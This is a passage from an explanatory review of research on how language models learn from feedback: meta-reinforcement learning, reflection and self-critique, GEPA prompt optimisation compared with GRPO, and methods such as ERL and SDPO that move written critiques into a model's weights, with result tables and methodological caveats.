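Developers can also train a model to explore. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on many such games, which raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a point of reward each time the model tried a new button raised the share further, from about 50 to 70 per cent. The model learned from the games' scores both by reading them in the prompt and through weight updates, whose size depended on those scores.

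The idea predates chatbots. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a small network that took its last action and last reward as inputs at every step. Its internal memory lasted through several episodes of one task and was wiped before the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusted the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that this encourages exploration without rewarding it directly, because the sooner the network learns how the task works, the more reward it can get in the remaining episodes.

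With ten buttons and 100 presses, the trained network scored 83.5 points on average. The Gittins index, a method designed for such games, scored 82.8, and random pressing scored 49.9. With 50 buttons and 500 presses, the network scored 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it matched the Gittins index, so the network could represent the better strategy but reinforcement learning had not found it.

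Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate whole learning histories, in which ordinary reinforcement learning programs began badly at a task and gradually improved. The transformer learned to predict each next action from the preceding observations, actions and rewards. Because the programs kept improving, an accurate prediction had to be slightly better than the play in the context. On new tasks, the transformer improved through trial and error with its weights fixed, and it needed less experience than the programs it had copied. It also did well on a bandit game, while a transformer trained only on expert play did poorly. Ordinary text contains few complete records of someone improving from numerical scores, which may be one reason language models are poor at this without special training.

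*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, which applies the approach of RL² to a language model. Qwen3-4B gets up to three attempts at a task, and in later attempts it can use the record of earlier ones and its own notes on them. The weight update also credits each attempt for rewards earned in later ones. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the first receives 0.6 of the second's reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it nothing. Training can therefore make a failed attempt more likely if it uncovers something useful.

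The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the study, which trained on the same number of attempts.

| Task | Ordinary RL, one attempt | Ordinary RL, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
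| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer gained far more from second and third attempts, but its first-attempt accuracy was lower on two of the three tasks. That trade is reasonable only when the model can try again. The written notes also account for part of the result. When the prompt contained only the record of earlier attempts, LaMer still beat ordinary training on MineSweeper and Webshop over three attempts, but it solved only 34.8 per cent of Sokoban puzzles.

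The ability to adapt carried over to new kinds of task. After training on four types of simulated household chore, LaMer solved 81 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, a type it had not practised, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Training stored this ability in the weights, so it lasts, but anything the model learns about a particular task by reading its scores is lost when the context is cleared.

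## Do reflection and self-critique supply what the score leaves out?

LaMer's gains came partly from the notes its models wrote about their failed attempts. Two methods from 2023, Reflexion and Self-Refine, made such notes the main way for a model to improve without changing its weights. In Reflexion, the model attempts a task, gets outside feedback, such as test results, and writes a short reflection on what to do differently. The reflection goes into the prompt for the next attempt. In Self-Refine, the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, usually with no outside help.

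Reflexion resembles Self-Refine, but its notes can contain facts the model did not have before, such as a test result showing that a program returned 7 instead of 8. In Self-Refine, the criticism draws only on the answer and what the model already knows. This can still help when a mistake is easier to recognise than to avoid, as in the Game of 24.

### Criticism without outside evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their answers on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. The revised answers were sometimes worse than the originals.

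Reviewing its own answers can lower a model's accuracy even when it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of questions right, and on review corrects 15 per cent of its wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. It gains 3 points and loses 4, so accuracy falls to 79 per cent. If it had a pass/fail score for each answer, it could revise only the wrong ones, and the same review would raise accuracy to 83 per cent.

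Later work found more ability to self-correct. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' written reasoning and let them continue. A range of open-weight models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it. The researchers suggest that the training behind newer reasoning models amplifies an existing ability. If so, a score that the model never reads can still teach it to check its work. But a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than one of its own, since the model might never have written it.

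Outside comments still help, especially with small models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without a comment on what was wrong. On 2,000 answers with deliberate faults, the comment raised the share of successful repairs from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for a large model and from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent for a small one. On 1,000 examples that were more natural, the share rose from 70 to 89 per cent for the large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the small one. The judge checked whether each revision dealt with the issue in the comment, so part of the gain came from telling the model which fault would count. Users' comments also do this in practice, because users often don't state everything they want in their questions.

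### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A Reflexion note helps with another attempt at the same task. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) instead uses reflection to write general instructions that the model reads before every task of a given kind. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented it in *GEPA* as an alternative to reinforcement learning. The model's weights stay fixed, and the lessons last because developers keep the prompt. The prompt contains no feedback on the model's answer to a new question, so first-attempt accuracy is a fair measure.

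GEPA starts with a simple prompt and repeats the following steps until it has used a set number of rollouts:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on three training tasks.
2. An evaluator scores each result and, where possible, adds text such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of each attempt, the scores and the text, and writes a revised prompt.
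4. The system tries the same three tasks with the revised prompt. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. If a system uses several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

Always revising the best prompt so far can stop yielding improvements, so GEPA keeps a more varied pool. For each validation task, it records which prompts scored highest. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 to 6 out of ten, and prompt B solves only tasks 7 and 8. B has a much lower average, but GEPA keeps it as a possible starting point because it solves tasks that A can't. GEPA drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every task. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random from those left, called the Pareto frontier, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks.

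One of the test systems answered questions that require several Wikipedia articles. Its original prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query. GEPA's prompt included an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, and an instruction to use the second to find what is missing. For example, if the first article gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region's population.

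### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for every task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
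| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

In the ICLR 2026 version, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The 35-fold reduction comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But that prompt improved on the original by only 1.7 points, and GRPO made the model slightly worse. On AIME, GRPO beat GEPA by 6 points.

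The GRPO runs trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 500 steps, with twelve attempts at each of four problems per step. The researchers tried several learning rates and other settings by hand. The low rank probably didn't limit GRPO, since Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics. GEPA also kept a similar lead on a version of HoVer when GRPO trained all the weights. The amount of training is a more serious concern, because most tasks had 150 training examples or fewer and, according to the paper, other GRPO projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The comparison is therefore good evidence about learning quickly from few examples, but weaker evidence about what GRPO can eventually learn.

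### Which difference produced the lead?

GEPA uses written feedback, stores what it learns in a prompt, and searches through a varied pool of candidates. GRPO does none of these, so GEPA's lead over GRPO doesn't show that hiding the reward from the policy was the problem. The main comparison had no version of GEPA that received only scores, but other results in the paper help separate the effects of the three differences.

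Storing the lessons in a prompt apparently gave no advantage by itself. MIPROv2, an older method that chooses a prompt's instructions and worked examples by the scores they produce, raised Qwen3-8B's average by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 for GRPO and 9.6 for GEPA.

GEPA's gains depended heavily on its search method. On the first four tasks in the table, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, but only 6.1 when it always revised the best prompt so far. GRPO gained 2.3 on those tasks, so the change cut GEPA's lead over GRPO from about 10 points to 4. Tests with GPT-4.1 mini also suggest that the search method matters. TextGrad and Trace, two other methods that rewrite prompts, had access to the same kind of written feedback, though not separately for each prompt in a system. They gained 6.1 and 3.3 points, similar to MIPROv2's 5.6, while GEPA gained 12.2.

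The content of the feedback probably mattered too. GEPA's largest leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback named the documents the system still had to find. GRPO's score didn't include those names. On PUPA, the feedback only split the score into one mark for response quality and another for leaked private data, as critics of merged scores ask for, and GEPA led by 5.2 points. But GEPA also read the attempts and used its own search, so we can't credit this lead to the separate marks alone.

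GEPA still depends on numerical scores to select which revisions to keep. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) explains that SkillOpt, a related method that edits a written guide for the model, also accepts an edit only if it raises the score on held-out tasks. Both methods use written feedback to propose changes and the score to check whether those changes helped.

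### Later tests and combinations

Later tests showed limits to GEPA's efficiency. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250 calls ended with the original prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, this happened in 5 per cent of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA in two phases on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI agents. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly by adding lessons about particular tasks. Some details seemed copied from the first set of tasks, and the prompt transferred badly to the second.

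*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combined reflection with weight updates. It alternated between GEPA, which revised a set of prompts, and reinforcement learning, which trained the model while it used those prompts. Agrawal was also a lead researcher on this project, but its paper claims less for prompts than GEPA's did, noting that rewriting them typically can't match the gains from changing the weights.

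Combining new prompts with reinforcement learning matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. The researchers estimated from fitted curves that the combination's accuracy would also level off higher, at 47.4 per cent rather than 43.0 on predicting the output of programs, 49.2 rather than 46.4 on mathematics, and 25.0 rather than 17.3 on a hard version of HoVer. On HoVer, the trained weights scored 11.6 per cent with the original prompt, the new prompts scored 10.6 with the original weights, and the two together scored 21.2. In mathematics, nearly all the gain came from the trained weights.

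In another experiment, the model had to find a path between two points in a network, a puzzle it almost never solved at first. GRPO learns least from problems the model rarely solves. Reinforcement learning alone earned almost no reward for about 250 steps. The combined method began to succeed after about 50, because its feedback showed where each path went wrong and GEPA could put the lesson into the prompt. But reinforcement learning eventually began to improve without written feedback, so in this case the feedback saved time rather than making an unlearnable task learnable.

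In *P^2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to help GRPO with mathematics problems that the model solved at most once in six attempts. GEPA wrote reasoning instructions for these problems, and the model tried them again with the instructions in its prompt. The update then treated each answer as a response to the problem alone, so that the model would learn to solve such problems without the instructions.

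The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, with no added instructions in the prompt. GRPO with eight attempts per problem used as many rollouts as the combined method.

| Training | DeepMath problems | DeepScaler problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, six attempts per problem | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| GRPO, eight attempts per problem | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| GRPO with one round of reflection | 50.4 | 47.8 |
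| GRPO with GEPA | 63.0 | 64.7 |

The drop from 60.5 to 56.4 when GRPO made more attempts suggests that results can vary by several points between runs, but the combined method beat every GRPO run in the table. The original Qwen model wrote the instructions in these runs, and having the much larger Kimi-K2 write them instead gave smaller gains. A single round of reflection did worse than ordinary GRPO, which again suggests that the search matters.

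### When models fail to use good feedback

Reflection also requires the model to act on what it reads. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. A model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but software removed the final answer from its comments. The model then tried again, up to ten times. The tests covered three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

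Detailed comments helped more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. After ten rounds on AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3 per cent of the problems with detailed comments, 26.7 points more than with the bare statement. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it reached 96.5 per cent, a gain of 10.6 points. Both kinds of feedback went into the prompt, so this comparison is some of the clearest evidence that the content of feedback matters independently of where it is placed.

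But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. The best were still 15 to 25 per cent short on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent short on GPQA. On multiplication with an unfamiliar set of rules, no model got above 20 per cent. Another model classified the problems that the Claude models never solved on four of the tasks. It attributed 63 to 100 per cent of these failures to "feedback resistance" and most of the others to poor feedback.

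The term may be misleading because it covers any failure to apply clear and accurate feedback, so a model that understands a correction but can't carry out the calculation would count as resistant. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and the model's confidence, how familiar the subject was, or how many steps the problem needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Ruling out answers the model had already tried improved the results but didn't close the gap. The researchers suggested training models to use feedback better. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do so.

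### Making reflection part of training

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, ERL, that adds a reflection and a second attempt to each round of training. The model attempts a task and receives written feedback and a score. If the score is low, it writes a reflection and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt, so training favours reflections that lead to success. Reinforcement learning trains the model on both attempts and the reflection. A further step trains it to produce successful second attempts from the original task alone, so that it can do without reflection later.

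The researchers tested ERL on two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, without telling the models the rules, and on HotpotQA with a search tool. Ordinary reinforcement learning used ten attempts per task, while ERL used five first attempts and five second attempts. In another version, the model read the full record of its first attempt and a general instruction to improve, but wrote no reflection. The table shows the average final reward, where 1 is the maximum.

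| Model and task | Ordinary RL | Second attempt without reflection | Full ERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Writing a reflection helped in all six cases, even though the model could read its first attempt either way. However, about two thirds of Qwen's large gain on Sokoban came without reflection. On FrozenLake, Qwen did worse with a second attempt and no reflection than with ordinary training. The Sokoban result may be better evidence of hard exploration than of a general limit of scores. In the LaMer study, ordinary reinforcement learning brought a Qwen model of the same size to about 42 per cent on Sokoban, although the set-ups differed.

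ERL can also save successful reflections and show them to the model in later rounds. This made little difference in most cases, and Olmo did slightly better on Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model which reflects poorly may keep repeating its early misunderstandings.

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained Qwen3.5-4B only on its own explanations. The model worked on a software problem, read the record of its attempt, and explained which decisions had been right or wrong and why. Training made it more likely to write that explanation when shown the same record. The researchers never trained the model directly on its actions, and the prompts for later attempts contained no explanation.

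The researchers compared this with GRPO on problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, a selection that favours GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the original model solved 44.2 per cent. It solved 49.2 per cent after 20 updates on its explanations and 48.0 per cent after 40 updates of GRPO, a difference of six problems. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO reached 25.3 per cent, while the paper reports the result for explanations as 26.8 per cent in one place and 29.0 per cent in another. The new method's main advantage was speed, since it needed about half as many attempts as GRPO for the same number of updates. It also used no verifier to judge the final code, although the model could read the results of commands it ran.

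Light and colleagues also trained the model on individual problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. It then reached success rates of 1.75 per cent on one problem and 3.29 per cent on another. This is weak evidence that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. A model that already succeeded at those rates would have a 32 per cent chance of failing 64 times in a row on the first problem and a 12 per cent chance on the second, and the researchers had picked the problems because of those failures.

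Their analysis of individual steps bears more directly on what a score leaves out. They had GPT-6 Astra label each step in a set of attempts as correct or incorrect, then checked which steps training had made more likely. Training on explanations raised the likelihood of 32 per cent of the correct steps and 21 per cent of the incorrect ones. GRPO raised it for nearly equal shares, 44 and 45 per cent. In another run, the researchers asked the model to explain after each success how it could have solved the problem more directly. Its later attempts were about 12 per cent shorter than with the usual explanations, though nothing in the training penalised length.

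## Can feedback read in context be moved into the weights?

A critique in the conversation helps a model only while the model can read it. To improve the model's first answers, which come before any critique, training has to move the lesson into the weights. The simplest approach is to include critiques in the training conversations and reward good answers both before and after them. Song and colleagues tried this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* and found that the model mostly learned to use critiques, while its first answers hardly improved.

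### Better second attempts, unchanged first attempts

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the critic. The critic read the problem and Llama's answer, explained any mistakes in under 200 words, and ended by stating whether the answer was correct. If it was wrong, Llama tried again with the critique in its context. Training used GRPO to raise the total reward over both attempts.

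One task was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about five people who each either always tell the truth or always lie. Accuracy reached 63.6 per cent on second attempts but only 35.2 per cent on first attempts. The critiques made no visible difference to first attempts, since ordinary GRPO, with one attempt and no critiques, reached 37.3 per cent. The difference between 35.2 and 37.3 per cent is about four of the 200 test puzzles, which could easily be chance.

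This happens because a critique is in the context only when the model writes its second answer. If that answer succeeds, the update makes it more likely after a critique of that kind, but does not train the model to write the corrected answer the first time.

A second puzzle, Shortest Path, asks for a route through a grid with obstacles, or the word "infeasible" if there is none. Song and colleagues saw ordinary GRPO get stuck on answering "infeasible" whatever the grid. First-attempt accuracy ended at about 38 per cent with either kind of GRPO, which is what always answering "infeasible" would score if 38 per cent of the grids had no route. Second attempts reached 83.6 per cent. In one published example, from a run with one of the improved methods, the critique listed the squares leading to the destination and the second attempt followed them. A model given such directions can do well on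 its second attempt without learning to find a route.

But on a third puzzle, Binary Matrix, the critiques greatly improved first attempts. The model gets a small grid of zeros and ones and must find how far each cell is from the nearest zero. First-attempt accuracy was 12.5 per cent with ordinary GRPO and 95.0 per cent when training included critiques and second attempts. The same weights produce the first and second attempts, so a procedure learned while revising can carry over to first attempts. The untrained model solved only about one in a thousand of these puzzles, which left ordinary GRPO with few successes to reinforce, and the puzzle has no easy fallback answer like "infeasible". These differences may explain the exception, but the experiment doesn't test them.

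### Training on revised answers

Song and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first trains the model on its revised answers as if it had written them in response to the original question alone. The prompt for the revision tells the model to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique, since mentioning it would confuse a user who had never seen it. P^2O does much the same with answers written under GEPA's instructions.

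The method needs a different baseline from GRPO's. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and all eight revised answers are. GRPO's baseline would be the average reward of the revised answers, so every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. The method instead subtracts the average reward of the first attempts, 0.25, which gives each revised answer an advantage of 0.75. When all the revised answers are correct, their advantages are zero only if all the first attempts were correct too. In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, this baseline worked clearly better than the usual one.

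The method isn't an exact policy gradient, because the model wrote the revised answers with a critique that it won't have later. An exact version would multiply each update by the answer's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. On a set of competition problems, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 10⁶², because small differences at each token multiply over an answer of about a thousand tokens. This makes the correction useless in practice, so the researchers left it out and accepted some bias. Versions that kept a limited correction were less stable and less accurate.

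### Predicting the critique

The second remedy uses the critique's own words in the update. A separate prompt asks the model to criticise the answer it has just written, and training makes the critic's actual words more likely:

loss = −log π(critique | question, answer)

The model also keeps learning from the rewards for both attempts. The extra loss doesn't directly train it to write better answers, so it isn't obvious why first attempts should improve. Song and colleagues offer a mathematical argument based on a simplified model of early training. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs on the order of a thousand attempts to estimate reliably which way to change even one of its internal features. Successes may also depend on only a few features, leaving the rest untrained. The model gets a critique after every attempt, including failures, and predicting it trains many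 more features.

The table gives first-attempt accuracy in per cent. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and DAPO and DeepMath are two collections of training problems.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Training on revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
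| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Both remedies beat both kinds of GRPO in every row of the table. The gains were very large on two of the puzzles, whose training and test examples were generated by the same software, and much smaller in mathematics. On a story-writing test scored by a judging model, the average score was 8.80 out of 10 after training on revised answers, 8.40 after training to predict critiques, and 6.83 after ordinary GRPO.

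The researchers also tested Feedback Descent, a method that uses written comparisons to improve a prompt without changing the weights. It reached 8.25 on the stories but solved only 5.5 per cent of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, no better than the untrained model. A good prompt can evidently help this model a lot with writing stories the judge likes, but it isn't enough to make the model solve these puzzles.

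However, the critic was about thirty times the size of the model it was teaching. When it writes out a route through a grid, it gives the answer as well as a criticism, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. The model trained with GRPO had no such help. The results show that training can move the content of critiques into the weights, but not how well the methods would work with a critic no better than the model itself.

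### Replacing the critique with a verdict

To test how much the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or its opposite, so the model read only its score in words. Training on revised answers then worked much worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. Since the feedback went to the same place in both versions, the difference must come from its content.

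On Knights and Knaves puzzles, the model needed both full critiques and a way to get their content into the weights. With GRPO over two attempts, neither critiques nor verdicts had much effect on its first attempts. Full critiques improved those attempts only after the researchers added a training step that carried the lesson over to answers written without critiques.

The experiment doesn't compare a verdict that the model reads with the same verdict used only as a reward. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to making this comparison. In its method, a model answers a question and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. If the answer is wrong, the software adds "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over", and the model writes another answer. If it is right, the software adds a different stock phrase to have the model rephrase it. The only feedback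 in these phrases is the pass/fail score.

Training has two stages. The model first learns from 6,000 of its own revisions that ended in a correct answer. The trained reviser then becomes the self-teacher. It reads a new answer and its accompanying phrase, and the model learns to match the self-teacher's predictions without reading either. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks.

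| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| First stage only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Both stages | 60.3 | 51.5 |

A model can therefore benefit from reading its score, even if the score is only one bit. But the method differs from GRPO in other ways besides where the score goes. Most of the gain came from the first stage, which trained the model on selected revisions and made its answers much longer. The second stage roughly halved the answers' length and added a few points. GRPO was also a weak baseline here, since plain fine-tuning on correct answers did slightly better with the same questions and amount of sampling.

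Before training, letting Qwen revise its answer after a verdict raised its accuracy on a competition test by only 1.1 points. After the first stage of training, it raised accuracy by 5.0 points. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that most models barely responded to reading their own scores. A model may need to learn how to use a score before putting one in its prompt has much effect.

### How SDPO uses feedback

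Training on a revised answer shows the model something better, but doesn't identify the mistake in the original. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, the method that Hübotter and colleagues introduced, keeps the original answer and works out how the feedback bears on each part of it:

1. The model answers a question in the usual way.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message.
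3. The self-teacher, with the feedback in its prompt, rereads the answer and computes how probable each token now is. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The update moves the model's probabilities, computed without the feedback, towards the self-teacher's.

The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A = log [ π(token | x, f, answer so far) / π(token | x, answer so far) ]

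Here x is the question and f is the feedback. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, the advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If it raises the probability from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability doesn't change, the advantage is zero. SDPO calculates the advantage for the 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position, depending on the experiment, so it can also raise the probability of a token that the model didn't generate.

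In the paper's example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." A Python range stops just before its second number, so removing the "+ 1" excludes n. With the feedback in its prompt, the self-teacher assigns different token probabilities mainly at the end of the range, where it favors tokens that would exclude n, whereas GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same negative advantage. The feedback doesn't mention the "+ 1", so the model finds it using its existing knowledge of Python.

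The same example shows how this kind of training can go wrong. The question asked for the numbers from 1 to n, and the next user who asks it may want n included. Moving the objection into the weights trains the model to follow it even when no user has raised it, so with enough repetition the model would start leaving out n for everyone. SDPO is therefore better suited to feedback about what the question already required, such as an error message from a program that should have run, than to one user's extra preferences.

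SDPO takes little more computing than GRPO, because rereading an answer is much faster than writing one. But it can be unstable, because the self-teacher is a copy of the model being trained and a change in one affects the other. When Hübotter and colleagues kept the self-teacher identical to the model throughout training, the best accuracy on programming problems was 36.1 per cent and training eventually broke down. Keeping the self-teacher fixed gave 48.8 per cent, and updating it slowly gave 49.3 per cent.

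*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that even a slowly updated self-teacher did worse than a fixed one in its tests with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model learns to sound more confident and then, as its own teacher, provides still more confident examples. The two studies disagree less than it may seem, since the fixed and slowly updated versions in the first study differed by half a percentage point.

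### Results on programming problems

The main test of SDPO used 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The self-teacher could read error messages, failed tests and, if another attempt in the same group had solved the problem, that solution. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2 per cent. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. However, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, the test reused the training problems.

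Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on correct answers that the self-teacher wrote after reading the feedback. This took twice as many generated answers per step and reached 42.7 per cent. It is a cruder version of training on revised answers because it ignores the self-teacher's incorrect ones.

SDPO's lead over GRPO depended on the size of the model. It was large for Qwen3-8B and slight for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older series. This is probably because the self-teacher has to infer from an error message which tokens caused the error, and a weak model will often get this wrong. A blend of 90 per cent GRPO and 10 per cent SDPO worked much better than SDPO alone for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but slightly worse for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that an external score helps most when the model can't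 reliably interpret its feedback.

### What the self-teacher reads

Hübotter and colleagues varied what went into the self-teacher's prompt. Before training, they had the self-teacher write new answers to the problems, and the middle column of the table shows the percentage it got right. The last column shows the trained model's accuracy, in per cent, after 60 steps.

| Self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher, before training | Model, after training |
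|---|---|---|
| Errors and failed tests | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A correct solution by the same model, if there was one | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and a copy of the original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With only error messages and failed tests as feedback, the model reached 39.9 per cent, close to the 41.2 per cent that GRPO reached after 80 steps. It clearly beat GRPO only when the self-teacher could also read a correct solution. The headline result is therefore weaker evidence for the value of error messages than it first appears, although adding them to a solution still raised the score by 5.7 points.

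Including the original attempt in the prompt made matters worse. The self-teacher tended to repeat it, and its new answers led to the same test output as the original 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the attempt was left out. The trained model's answers also became less varied, which reduces exploration.

In one experiment, written feedback didn't help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors. The average score was 26.3 per cent with feedback from running the code and 30.4 per cent without it. Results varied widely between the three runs, but the version with feedback scored lower in each. One suggested explanation is that KernelBench already gives finely graded scores, so written feedback may be redundant there, whereas it can add much more to a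 pass/fail result.

### One number for the whole attempt

SDPO uses richer feedback than GRPO and also gives each token its own advantage, so either difference could explain why it outperforms GRPO. To separate the two, Hübotter and colleagues replaced SDPO's advantages in each attempt with their average, so that every token shared one advantage, as in GRPO. This version still clearly outperformed GRPO. Using a separate advantage for each position worked better, and using separate advantages for 100 candidate tokens at each position worked best.

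So GRPO was limited less by giving each attempt a single number than by basing that number only on which attempts passed. All the failures in a group get the same number. SDPO's average depends on how much the feedback changed the probabilities of the tokens in each attempt, so two programs that fail for different reasons can get different values. The model can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Schulman's limit on the information in an update still applies, but it is much higher when the advantage can take many values.

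In all these versions, only the self-teacher reads the feedback. With the averaged advantage, the policy receives the same kind of signal as in standard reinforcement learning, yet it learns more. This is some of the best evidence that the content of the feedback matters even when the policy can't read it, although SDPO still needs some copy of the model to read the feedback in order to compute the averaged advantage.

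### What "scalar-only" means in SDPO

Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO with only a score as feedback, on multiple-choice science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. The software used the scores to find a successful attempt in the group, then put that attempt, rather than the score, in the self-teacher's prompt as the correct solution. When the self-teacher reread a failed attempt at a chemistry question, its prompt therefore contained a complete answer, including the right letter. If every attempt in the group failed, there was no solution to show.

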